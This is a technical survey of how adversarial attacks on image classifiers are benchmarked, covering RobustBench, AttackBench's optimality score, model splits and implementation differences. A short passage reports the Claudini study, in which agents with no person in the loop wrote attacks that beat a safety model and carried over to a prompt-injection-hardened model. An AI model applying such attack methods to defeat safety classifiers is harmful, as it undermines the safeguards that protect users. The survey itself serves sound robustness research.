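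Testing on recent adversarially trained models reveals differences between attacks that all work. The better attacks usually come within a percentage point of each other on these models, and their order depends on the few images where one attack succeeds and another fails. A ranking from older defences is useful today only if it also holds on these models.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations on a set of models that includes all of these kinds. It warned that ranking attacks on one model risks overfitting, since an attack can work well on that model but badly on others.

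### RobustBench as a source of models

Most testers take their models from RobustBench, where a single line of code loads a network. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submission themselves, and they admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

1. **The gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero.** A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels fails this condition. Gradient-based attacks can't move on such a model, attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and a smooth substitute for the gradient has to suit the particular defence, so it is hard to standardise.
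2. **The forward pass is deterministic.** A classifier with a random component may label the same picture differently on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition. The randomness also adds noise to the gradients.
3. **There is no optimisation loop at test time.** Some defences run an optimiser on each picture before or while classifying it. Computing gradients through that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

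Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules, except those with a proof of robustness, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules once there is a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

RobustBench's rules exclude many of the models on which a standard attack is most likely to fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes one such model, a randomised classifier trained without adversarial examples, and reports 76.63% robust accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is higher than any model in RobustBench's zoo reaches at this budget. But the figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages the gradient over 20 draws, and it isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures.

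RobustBench covers the L∞ and L2 budgets described earlier. It also has leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog, but these can't be used to rank attacks because no attacker is involved. The table below combines the counts and averages that Bunzel published in July 2026 with the top entries in the model zoo from Croce and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average robust accuracy | Best in the zoo | Architecture of the best |
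|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 84.97% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 42.66% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 59.68% | Swin-L |

The CIFAR-10 leader for L∞ is the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranked it first in June 2026. Bunzel ranked a MeanSparse model first, at 75.28%, because he used AutoAttack's figures, but the zoo lists the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found, which is 73.10% for that model. On ImageNet, the leader is a Swin-L transformer trained with MIMIR. Another Swin-L, by Liu and colleagues, is 0.12 points behind, or six images out of 5,000.

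The best models use different architectures on the two datasets. Each of the ten best L∞ models on CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet or contains one, and the highest-ranked transformer is 43rd, at 57.58%. The ten best on ImageNet all use Swin transformers, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) or both. If an attack does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet, the cause may be the larger images, the larger number of classes or the different architectures.

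RobustBench grew quickly at first but has since stopped growing. In late 2020, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranked 45 defences for L∞ and eight for L2, all on CIFAR-10, and the best L∞ model had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. The 2021 version of the paper, by Croce and colleagues, reported more than 120 evaluations, and Bunzel found 186 robust models. The newest models date from 2024. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded that the code had last changed on 31 March 2025. Tests on the top of the leaderboard in late 2026 will therefore use models that are at least two years old.

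### Two zoos side by side

AttackBench and *RobustBlack* both took models from RobustBench. Cinà and colleagues used them in AttackBench to rank white-box attacks, while Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used them in *RobustBlack* to test whether black-box attacks still work on strong defences. The table identifies each model by the researchers who trained it. Where AttackBench doesn't specify which of a group's networks it used, the table gives the range for that group. A dash means that RobustBench's model zoo has no figure for the model, although the full leaderboard includes the certified model. The figure for k-Winners-Take-All, which is not in the zoo either, comes from the 2020 leaderboard.

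| Zoo | Model | Defence | Robust accuracy on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackBench, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 0% |
| | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Certified | – |
| | Stutz and colleagues, 2019 | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | – |
| | Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% |
| | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Adversarial training with synthetic images | 67.31% or 70.69% |
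| AttackBench, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | None | 0% |
| | Wong and colleagues, 2020 | Fast adversarial training | 26.24% |
| | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Adversarial training | 25.32% to 38.14% |
| | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2022 | Adversarial training of a transformer | 41.78% to 47.60% |
| RobustBlack, ImageNet | Salman and colleagues: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial training | 25.32%, 34.96%, 38.14% |
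| | Singh and colleagues: ViT-S with ConvStem | Adversarial training with convolutional first layers | 48.08% |
| | Liu and colleagues: ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L | Adversarial training with pretraining and heavy augmentation | 55.82%, 56.16%, 58.48%, 59.56% |
| | Bai and colleagues: ConvNeXtV2-L plus Swin-L | Mixture of an ordinary and a robust model | 58.50% |

Two of the CIFAR-10 defences in AttackBench are unusual. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training trains a network to be less confident as the perturbation grows, so that it can reject low-confidence inputs, including those from attacks not used in training. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor predictor of how the loss will change.

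AttackBench's CIFAR-10 model zoo has five models, one of each kind, and only one is a recent adversarially trained model. The overall score averages over all five, so the recent model counts for a fifth of the score. An attack can rank high by doing well on the undefended, certified and gradient-masked networks even if it is mediocre on the models that matter most today. The ImageNet zoo has no gradient-masked model, and its most robust network is at least 12 points below the current leader.

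RobustBlack's nine models have robust accuracies from about 25% to 60%, with five above 55%, but none relies on masked gradients or randomness. Djilani and colleagues suggested that later work cover such defences. They used an undefended ResNet-50 only as a separate baseline.

### How the choice of models distorts the result

A tester may drop a model because an attack can't run on it. Djilani and colleagues required all nine of their models to be compatible with every attack, including one that needs skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past that layer). This lets them compare every attack on every model, but one attack with narrow requirements then limits which models the other attacks are tested on. Keeping the model and recording the attack as not applicable would be more informative, because an attack that can't run on a new architecture has failed to carry over to it.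 Djilani and colleagues also required the models to have passed peer review, which tends to keep out the newest ones.

Testers also drop attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran 33 L∞ and 42 L2 implementations on CIFAR-10, but only 10 and 9 on ImageNet. To save computation, they left out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. This assumes that a poor result on CIFAR-10 predicts a poor result on ImageNet, which a study of ranking stability should test. In their own results, the original code for Auto-PGD was among the best L∞ implementations on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did far worse than another version of the same attack. An implementation they left out could have done poorly on CIFAR-10 and well on ImageNet.

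Several models from one training recipe can be mistaken for independent evidence. The 29 robust ImageNet models in the zoo come from only 13 papers, and the ten best come from five. In RobustBlack, seven of the nine models come from two papers, and the other two come from two other papers. If attack A beat attack B on those seven models and lost on the other two, it would win seven to two when counted by model but only tie two to two when counted by paper.

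Models from the same paper can respond very similarly to an attack. In RobustBlack, Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of the pictures for each of the four networks by Liu and colleagues, although two are transformers and two are convolutional. On the three networks by Salman and colleagues, its success rate ranged from 15% to 21%. A tester should therefore assume that models with a shared recipe might be interchangeable, even though they aren't always. One remedy is to average the results within each paper before averaging across papers.

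Models from different papers can also be related. MeanSparse alters networks that are already adversarially trained. Bai and colleagues' model mixes a robust network with an ordinary one and builds on the framework of Liu and colleagues. A tester who tunes on Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and then reports results on this mixture has probably tuned on part of the test model.

A less obvious distortion comes from the weak defences missing from the zoo. On the 2020 leaderboard, k-Winners-Take-All had 18.50% robust accuracy and four other defences had between 0.00% and 1.35%. None of these five can be loaded from the CIFAR-10 models in Croce and colleagues' zoo today. Its weakest robust L∞ model has 41.44%, and the next entry is the undefended network at 0.00%. Because the zoo is meant to collect the most robust networks, it no longer has most of the models that once showed the difference between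 a good attack and a bad one. A tester who wants them has to find the original authors' weights.

The model zoo has no models from 2025 or 2026, and papers from those years describe both familiar and unfamiliar designs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a plug-in module to adversarially trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 networks, both of which are common in the zoo. Nothing in the zoo closely resembles the ImageNet networks by Huang, Chen and Lin, which use DINOv3 pretraining. An attack that works on both designs would give better evidence than one that works on ten more entries from 2023.

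### Splitting the models

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to choose settings on one set of data and report results on another. Attacks tested only on the two much-used defences that Croce and colleagues warned about had no such safeguard at the level of models. The following procedure provides one:

1. **Group the models into families.** Networks from the same paper belong together, and so do a network and anything built from it. Beyond that, group them by how the defence works: adversarial training, masked gradients, mixtures of models, certified training and so on.
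2. **Choose a cut-off date.** Models from before it are available for tuning, and later ones are for testing. Keep at least one older family out of the tuning set as well.
3. **Tune the attack on the tuning models only.** Give each competing attack the same number of trial runs, because an attack with a hundred tried configurations has an advantage over one with default settings. Use different pictures from those in the final test.
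4. **Freeze the attack.** This covers the code, the loss, the number of steps, the restarts and any rule for choosing target classes.
5. **Run it on the test models and report every one.** This includes models on which the attack fails or can't run. Average within families before averaging across them.

If the designer changes the attack after seeing its results on the test models, those models become tuning models, and the next version needs new test models. Fixing a plain bug is a reasonable exception, as long as the designer reports the results from before and after the fix.

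A split by date alone is hard to interpret. In the zoo's ImageNet table, ten robust models date from 2022 or earlier and 19 from 2023 or 2024. The older ones have robust accuracies from 25.32% to 47.60%, and only one of the newer ones falls below that upper value. The newer group also has far more transformers and ConvNeXt networks. If two attacks change places between the groups, the reason could be the newer training, the greater robustness or the architecture. Holding back an older family helps to separate these explanations:

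| | Up to 2022 | 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet designs | Salman and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2, 38.14%: **tune** | Chen and colleagues, WideResNet-50-2, 40.60%: **test** |
| Transformers | Debenedetti and colleagues, XCiT-L12, 47.60%: **test** | MIMIR, Swin-L, 59.68%: **test** |

A new attack might lead an older one by a point on the tuning model. If that lead disappears on both transformers but not on Chen and colleagues' WideResNet, the architecture is the more likely cause. If it disappears on both newer models but not on the older transformer, the more likely cause is newer training. One model per cell is too few for a firm conclusion, but the zoo has only two ImageNet models from 2023 or 2024 for the upper right cell, so the tester would have to fill that cell with networks from outside the leaderboard.

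The number of images also matters. In the tutorial for the zoo, Croce and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four components on 50 images against the 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, and measured 52.00% accuracy. All four components on the full test set give 59.53%. The weaker test gave the lower accuracy only because of sampling error, since the standard error with 50 images is about seven points. Comparing two attacks on the same images removes much of this error, but a designer who picks settings on 50 images will still pick some that suit those 50 in particular.

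### What automated searches have shown on held-out models

Separating tuning from testing matters more when a computer searches for the attack, because it can try far more settings than a person. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each new defence from known parts. It chooses from eight basic attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and can combine them with different losses, numbers of steps, random starts and ways of averaging over a model's randomness.

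The program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers whose input and output have the same size, and replacing operations on the backward pass with smooth approximations. It tests each change with Auto-PGD and always checks the resulting images on the original model. It then builds a sequence of attacks by finding the best single attack, setting aside the images on which it succeeds, and repeating the search on the rest.

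To save time, the program tests many candidates on few pictures, keeps the best quarter and doubles the number of pictures. For instance, with 64 candidates and 100 pictures, 16 candidates would go on to 200 pictures and four of those to 400. The program uses the loss to rank candidates that succeed equally often. It chooses which settings to try next using a statistical model of earlier results.

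Yao and colleagues ran the search on 24 defences. For ten of them, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, and for the other 14 the result was similar or slightly better. This is good evidence that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the first ten models. It isn't evidence that any one of the discovered attacks is better than AutoAttack in general, because the same procedure ran a new search on each defence and could find a different attack each time.

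A tester who wants the tightest estimate of one model's robustness should run the search on that model, since any valid adversarial example counts, however the attacker found it. To rank attacks, the tester should instead search on the tuning models and keep the winning attack unchanged on the test models. The winner's score in the search is also too high by chance. If an attack truly succeeds on half of all pictures, its measured success on 100 of them has a standard error of five percentage points, and the best of 64 equally good attacks could look about ten points stronger than it is. Running all candidates on the same pictures and checking the finalists on more pictures both reduce this bias, but only scoring the winner on new pictures removes it.

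In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that automated methods could not yet invent truly new attacks. AI agents have since automated more of the work of attacking defences. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, publishes logs of agents trying to break published defences one at a time. The agents use models up to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. Like Yao and colleagues' program, the agents adapt to each defence, so a success shows that a particular defence can be broken, not that the same attack would work on others.

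*Claudini* (2026) comes closer to a held-out test, though on language models rather than image classifiers. Its agents, including Claude Code, wrote new white-box attack algorithms, tested them and added each one to a pool from which the next attempt could borrow, with no person in the loop. The researchers compared the results with more than 30 existing methods. They held back different things in three experiments:

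| Models used in the search | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model | Harmful queries | Up to 80% success, against at most 50% for existing methods |
| Several models on a task of forcing random outputs | The outputs to force | Better than existing methods, including automatically tuned versions |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B | Both the model and the task | The attacks also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B |

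Tuning the older methods gives them some of the same benefit of search. Without a comparison with these tuned versions, the new algorithms' lead might only have reflected better settings. The most striking result, the 80% figure, shows that an attack carries over to new queries on a model it was developed on. The test on Meta-SecAlign-70B is better evidence about new models, because that model is ten times the size of those in the search, its developers trained it to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), and the search had used neither the model nor the task.

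## Giving every attack the same conditions and scoring it

A ranking of attacks can still be unfair when the models are well chosen. Two attacks tested on the same model may differ in how much computation they used, how their designers measured success and whose code implemented them. Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper makes the comparison under its own conditions.

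### Why rankings from separate papers can't be combined

Suppose one paper reports that attack A succeeds on 60% of pictures at ε = 8/255, and another reports that attack B needs a median change of 6/255. B then succeeds on half of the pictures at 6/255, but its success rate at 8/255 could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A reader therefore can't tell which attack is stronger, even if both papers used the same model.

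Step counts are just as hard to compare. An ordinary PGD run of 100 steps takes 200 passes, 100 forward and 100 backward. With five random restarts it takes 1,000, and with nine target classes it takes 1,800, yet a paper may describe all three as "100 steps". Some attacks also search for their own settings while they run, which takes more passes.

Results also depend on the code, because most testers use a library's version of an attack rather than the original, and libraries change. According to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the maintainers of this early library raised the major version number whenever a bug fix changed a benchmark result, and told researchers to compare only results from the same major version.

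Research on language models has similar problems. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), most papers report an attack's success at a single setting, usually the one with the highest success rate for the available resources, and don't show how success grows with computation. Researchers usually run GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, with default settings that take many steps, which makes it look slow next to newer attacks.

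### How AttackBench runs an attack

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove these differences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. The benchmark stores a hash of each image, a short code computed from its contents, so later testers can check that they have the same images.

AttackBench counts an attack's forward and backward passes for each image by putting a wrapper around the model. The attack calls the wrapper as it would call the model, and the wrapper returns the model's outputs and gradients. The attack's own code stays unchanged, so the benchmark doesn't add bugs to it.

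Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes per picture, enough for 1,000 PGD steps. Once a picture's passes run out, the wrapper returns the correct label on every forward pass and a gradient of zero on every backward pass. The attack can't make further progress on that picture, but it can keep running without crashing, since other pictures in the same batch may still have passes left. Cinà and colleagues made an exception for the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), a minimum-distance attack from 2017, by shortening it to fit the limit. Most versions of CW take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run several times.

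A limit on running time would have favoured some versions of an attack over others. On the recent robust CIFAR-10 model, under the L2 norm, the original Auto-PGD code took 709 seconds and the version in AdvLib, another attack library, took 277, although both used between 1,850 and 1,990 passes and scored about the same. The limit on passes doesn't force attacks to use equal computation. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models, the original Auto-PGD used only about 1,530 passes.

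**Keeping the best example.** An attack can find an adversarial example at step 40 and lose it by step 100. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had succeeded. When they repeated the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, PGD had found and discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the pictures, and on 33% for a defence that randomly transforms its input. AttackBench's wrapper records the smallest successful change during the run, whatever the attack returns. The scores are therefore based on the best example found in each run, and calling the same library function without the wrapper may give weaker results.

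A fixed-budget attack such as PGD only succeeds or fails at a given ε, so AttackBench runs it at up to ten values of ε to obtain a distance. For L∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, until it has one value that works and one that doesn't. It then uses the remaining attempts to narrow the gap, testing the midpoint each time.

Suppose PGD can fool the model on a picture only with a budget of at least 5.3/255. Its first four attempts use budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (all over 255), and only the last succeeds. The other six use 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. The smallest budget tried that works is 5.3125/255, so AttackBench records that as the distance.

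This puts both kinds of attack on the same scale, but it is harder on the fixed-budget ones, which have to split the 2,000 passes among ten attempts. That leaves about 100 steps for each attempt, while a minimum-distance attack can use all its steps in one search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AttackBench by an overlapping team, adapts Auto-PGD to avoid the repeated runs. It changes ε during a single run, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

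### From distances to a score

After the run, each of the N pictures has a distance $d_i$, the size of the smallest successful change that attack a found. It is zero if the model was wrong from the start and infinite if the attack never succeeded. The robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of pictures with a larger distance:

$$\rho_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

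Plotted against ε, this gives a curve that starts at the model's clean accuracy ρ and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

$$\mathrm{Area}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

The area equals the average distance over all pictures, with every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

To judge whether an area is small, Cinà and colleagues compare it with that of an imaginary best attack, a*. For each picture, a* has the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. They set ε₀ to the point where the curve of a* reaches zero, which is the largest of these best known distances. The local optimality of attack a on one model is then

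$$\mathrm{LO}_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \mathrm{Area}_{a^*}} .$$

The product ρε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack found nothing. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ therefore scores 0, and one whose curve matches that of a* scores 1. Pictures that the model misclassified from the start have no effect on the score. (The formula in the AttackBench paper has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but the text explains the symbol as clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues write it as ρ(0).)

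Suppose four pictures are all classified correctly before the attack. The best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack A finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. The largest best known distance is 4, so ε₀ = 4 and A's 6 counts as 4. The area is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for a* and (1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75 for A. The score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 1.25/1.5 ≈ 0.83.

The same score can be worked out picture by picture. An attack earns credit for how far its distance lies below ε₀, and its score is its share of the credit available:

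| Picture | Best known distance | A's distance | Credit available | A's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 5 |

A needed a change 50% larger than the best known one on the fourth picture, but its score would be 0.83 whether it had found a distance of 4, 6 or 60 there, or no adversarial example at all. The cap at ε₀ hides failure completely on the most robust picture and partly on others. A total failure would lose half of the available credit on picture 1 but only a sixth on picture 3. Good attacks tend to differ most on the hard pictures, which have the least weight in this score.

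A single unusually robust picture can also raise every attack's score. If the best known distance for the fourth picture were 10 and A found 15, ε₀ would be 10. A would then get 23 of 24 credits and score 0.96, although it did no better on the other three pictures. Even with thousands of pictures, one outlier can set ε₀ for all of them.

Global optimality is the mean of the local scores over all M models:

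$$\mathrm{GO}_a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{LO}_{a,m}.$$

AttackBench ranks attacks by this number, separately for each norm and dataset, and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The highest-scoring attacks

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 |
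| L2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| L∞ | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

BIM is closely related to PGD. The other attacks introduced in the table are minimum-distance attacks. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) adjusts ε as it runs, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) controls the direction and size of the change separately, PDPGD is a primal-dual version of gradient descent, and σ-zero is designed to change as few input values as possible.

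Only L0 has a clear winner on both datasets. For the other norms, the two best attacks are at most 2.3 points apart, and on CIFAR-10 the gap is 0.1 points for L∞ and zero for L2. Auto-PGD does well even though it must split its passes among several values of ε. Its targeted version comes first for L∞ on both datasets, which is good evidence that AutoAttack's most useful component is still a strong choice for that norm.

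Speed can affect which attack to choose. For L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took about three times as long. VFGA, a fast L0 attack, needed 18 backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on 94.4% of images with no limit on ε. On ImageNet, its success rate fell to 63.6%.

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its original size doesn't determine the step length, and Cinà and colleagues report that none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. This is only a correlation, and the attacks differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show how much either feature contributes.

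Members of the AttackBench team co-wrote the papers on three of the leading attacks, σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two members wrote AdvLib, one of the best-scoring libraries. The team justifies its limit of 2,000 passes by citing the common use of 1,000 steps, partly in its own earlier papers. The code is public and the limit applies to every attack, but attacks designed for about 1,000 steps have an advantage over those whose default settings suit a different number.

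### One attack in different libraries

The choice of code can matter more than the choice of attack. Here are the scores of Auto-PGD in different implementations:

| Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 | 1 random start or 5 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 97.5 | ART, 77.5 | 1 random start or 5 |
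| L2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | Original code, 36.2 | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| L∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | Original code, 39.1 | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

A tester who ran only the ART version for L1 would conclude that Auto-PGD is one of the worst attacks. Cinà and colleagues traced the low score to the five random starts, which use up the allowed passes at the first values of ε, so the search ends before it reaches the smaller ones. The low score therefore comes partly from the benchmark's limit on passes. With a single ε and no such limit, five starts would normally make an attack stronger.

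The ImageNet gap is harder to explain. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the default losses differ but did not report a run with the losses swapped. The loss alone is unlikely to explain a 58-point gap, since cross-entropy was usually the slightly stronger of the two in Xie and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Until someone repeats the run with only the loss changed, a bug or another setting is just as plausible a cause.

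*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by members of the same team, credits the L1 score of 90.9 to AdvLib, but the model-by-model results in the extended AttackBench paper average about 91 for the original code and 81 for AdvLib's version.

Even the number of pictures in a batch can decide the result. In the main L∞ test on CIFAR-10, the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD stopped after a single forward pass when given 128 pictures per batch. With one picture per batch, it tied for first with the original code and AdvLib, at 98.5. The published scores are also unreliable for attacks that mostly failed. Cinà and colleagues list the Torchattacks version at 66 on the undefended network, where it succeeded on only 5.2% of pictures, about the share the network gets wrong without any attack. By their formula, it should have scored 0.

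The original code for the BB attack crashes unless every picture in the batch starts out misclassified. Foolbox's version of FMN for L0 crashes when it projects a picture back into the permitted region.

Testers can now repeat these comparisons with their own code using *AttackBenchLib*, a software package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues. It accepts any attack that takes a model, a batch of pictures and their labels and returns the altered pictures. It can also load attack implementations from several libraries. Its list of supported attacks doesn't include σ-zero, the leading L0 attack, so testers have to add it separately.

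### How the reference attack affects the scores

The best attack a* is only the best of those added to the benchmark so far. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, all of them can score close to 1 while finding distances far above the true minimum. Adding an attack can also change the scores of the others. In the example with four pictures, suppose a new attack finds a distance of 0.5 on the first picture. The available credit rises from 6 to 6.5, and A's score falls from 0.83 to 0.77.

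A better new attack can also raise a rival's score. Suppose instead that the new attack finds a distance of 3 on the fourth picture, where the best known distance was 4. The largest best known distance is now 3, so ε₀ falls to 3. A's distances of 4 and 6 on the last two pictures both count as 3, the same as the best known distances, and A scores a perfect 1. A is further from the best attack than before, but the lower cap removes the difference from its score. The effect is extreme here because there are only four pictures, but testers should still check whether ε₀ has changed before comparing scores from different versions of the leaderboard.

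If ε₀ stays the same, adding a new attack can't change the order of the older ones on a single model, because it divides all their credits by the same larger total. It can still change their order in the global ranking. For example, if it lowers the older attacks' scores by a tenth on one model and leaves them unchanged on the others, the attacks that scored highest on that model lose the most.

### A score over all budgets and a result at one budget

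Local optimality covers every ε from zero to ε₀, while the standard test on RobustBench uses a single value, so an attack can do better on one and worse on the other. To test this directly, Scionis and colleagues used the AttackBench score, renamed the Attack Optimality Index, to build teams of attacks on 17 robust models, then evaluated the teams on 13 others.

Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra pass. It can therefore choose two attacks that succeed on different pictures over two strong ones that succeed on the same pictures, which a ranking of single attacks can't do. It also saves computation, since some attacks added nothing more after 100 or 200 passes. The average scores on the new models were within 0.4 points of those on the models used for selection.

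For L∞, a team with 12,000 passes per picture scored at least as high as AutoAttack on ten of the 13 new models, averaging 99.57 against AutoAttack's 99.23. AutoAttack did better at the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, where the team matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models and AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.2 percentage points lower on average.

Comparing success rates at the standard budgets is more neutral than comparing scores. The reference for the scores comes from the same pool of attacks as the teams, so a team that included the whole pool at full length would score 100 by definition. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from its results at ten values of ε, because it doesn't return distances. To find the best attack at 8/255, a tester should compare success rates at that budget, with the same limit on passes for all attacks,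 and use the score for questions about the whole curve.

### Default settings and averages

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every implementation with its default settings. Their results show what a tester gets by installing a library and running the attack unchanged, but not which attack is best after tuning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the number of iterations needed differ substantially between attacks. An attack with bad defaults can therefore rank below a weaker one with good defaults.

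A tester can separate the two questions by scoring every attack twice, once with its default settings and once after the same number of tuning trials on the tuning models. If the ranking changes, the first one mostly reflected the settings. The CW attack needs particular care because shortening it to fit within 2,000 passes already departs from its designers' proposal.

The mean over models can hide an attack's failure on one of them. For L∞ on CIFAR-10, the ART and AdvLib versions of CW have almost the same average, 62.4 and 63.0. The ART version scores between 42 and 81 on all five models. The AdvLib version scores between 61 and 95 on four of them but only 0.6 on the fifth, which uses confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Reporting the lowest local score next to the mean would show this difference.

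## Checking whether the ranking holds from one model to the next

An average over a set of models shows which attack did best overall, but a tester applying an old ranking to a new model also needs to know how much the order varies between models. Cinà and colleagues list the local optimality of every L∞ implementation on each of the five CIFAR-10 models in AttackBench's appendix, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores below are theirs, and the rank statistics are new calculations from those scores.

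### Nine attacks on five models

The table includes one implementation of each attack: the original code for both versions of Auto-PGD and for FMN, Foolbox for BIM and DeepFool, and AdvLib for the rest. DeepFool is an early minimum-distance attack that treats the model as linear at each step.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarially trained, 2023 |
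|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| BIM | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 |
| PGD | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| PDPGD | 96.4 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner (CW) | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 |

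Targeted Auto-PGD scores between 94.7 and 99.8 and comes first on three of the five models. It is fifth on the confidence-calibrated model, though still less than three points behind the top attack. Auto-PGD is never lower than joint third, and DeepFool is always eighth or ninth. The attacks between these two change rank much more from model to model. FMN, for example, is second on the 2023 model and seventh on both the certified and the k-Winners-Take-All models.

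FAB has the largest reversal. It scores between 96.6 and 98.4 on four models but 0.6 on k-Winners-Take-All, although its success rate there is 99.9%. The success rate includes changes of any size. FAB got the model to mislabel almost every picture, but nearly always by changing the picture so much that the result earned no credit. A tester who looked only at the success rate would think FAB works about as well on this model as PGD, which succeeds on 100%.

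The likely cause is the linear approximation that FAB shares with DeepFool, which scores 0.9 on the same model. Because the output of a k-Winners-Take-All network can jump, a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary can be badly wrong. Both attacks also fail on this model in the L2 norm, with scores of about 1. Many of FAB's searches must also have ended early, because it used only about 850 passes per picture there, against nearly 2,000 on each of the other models.

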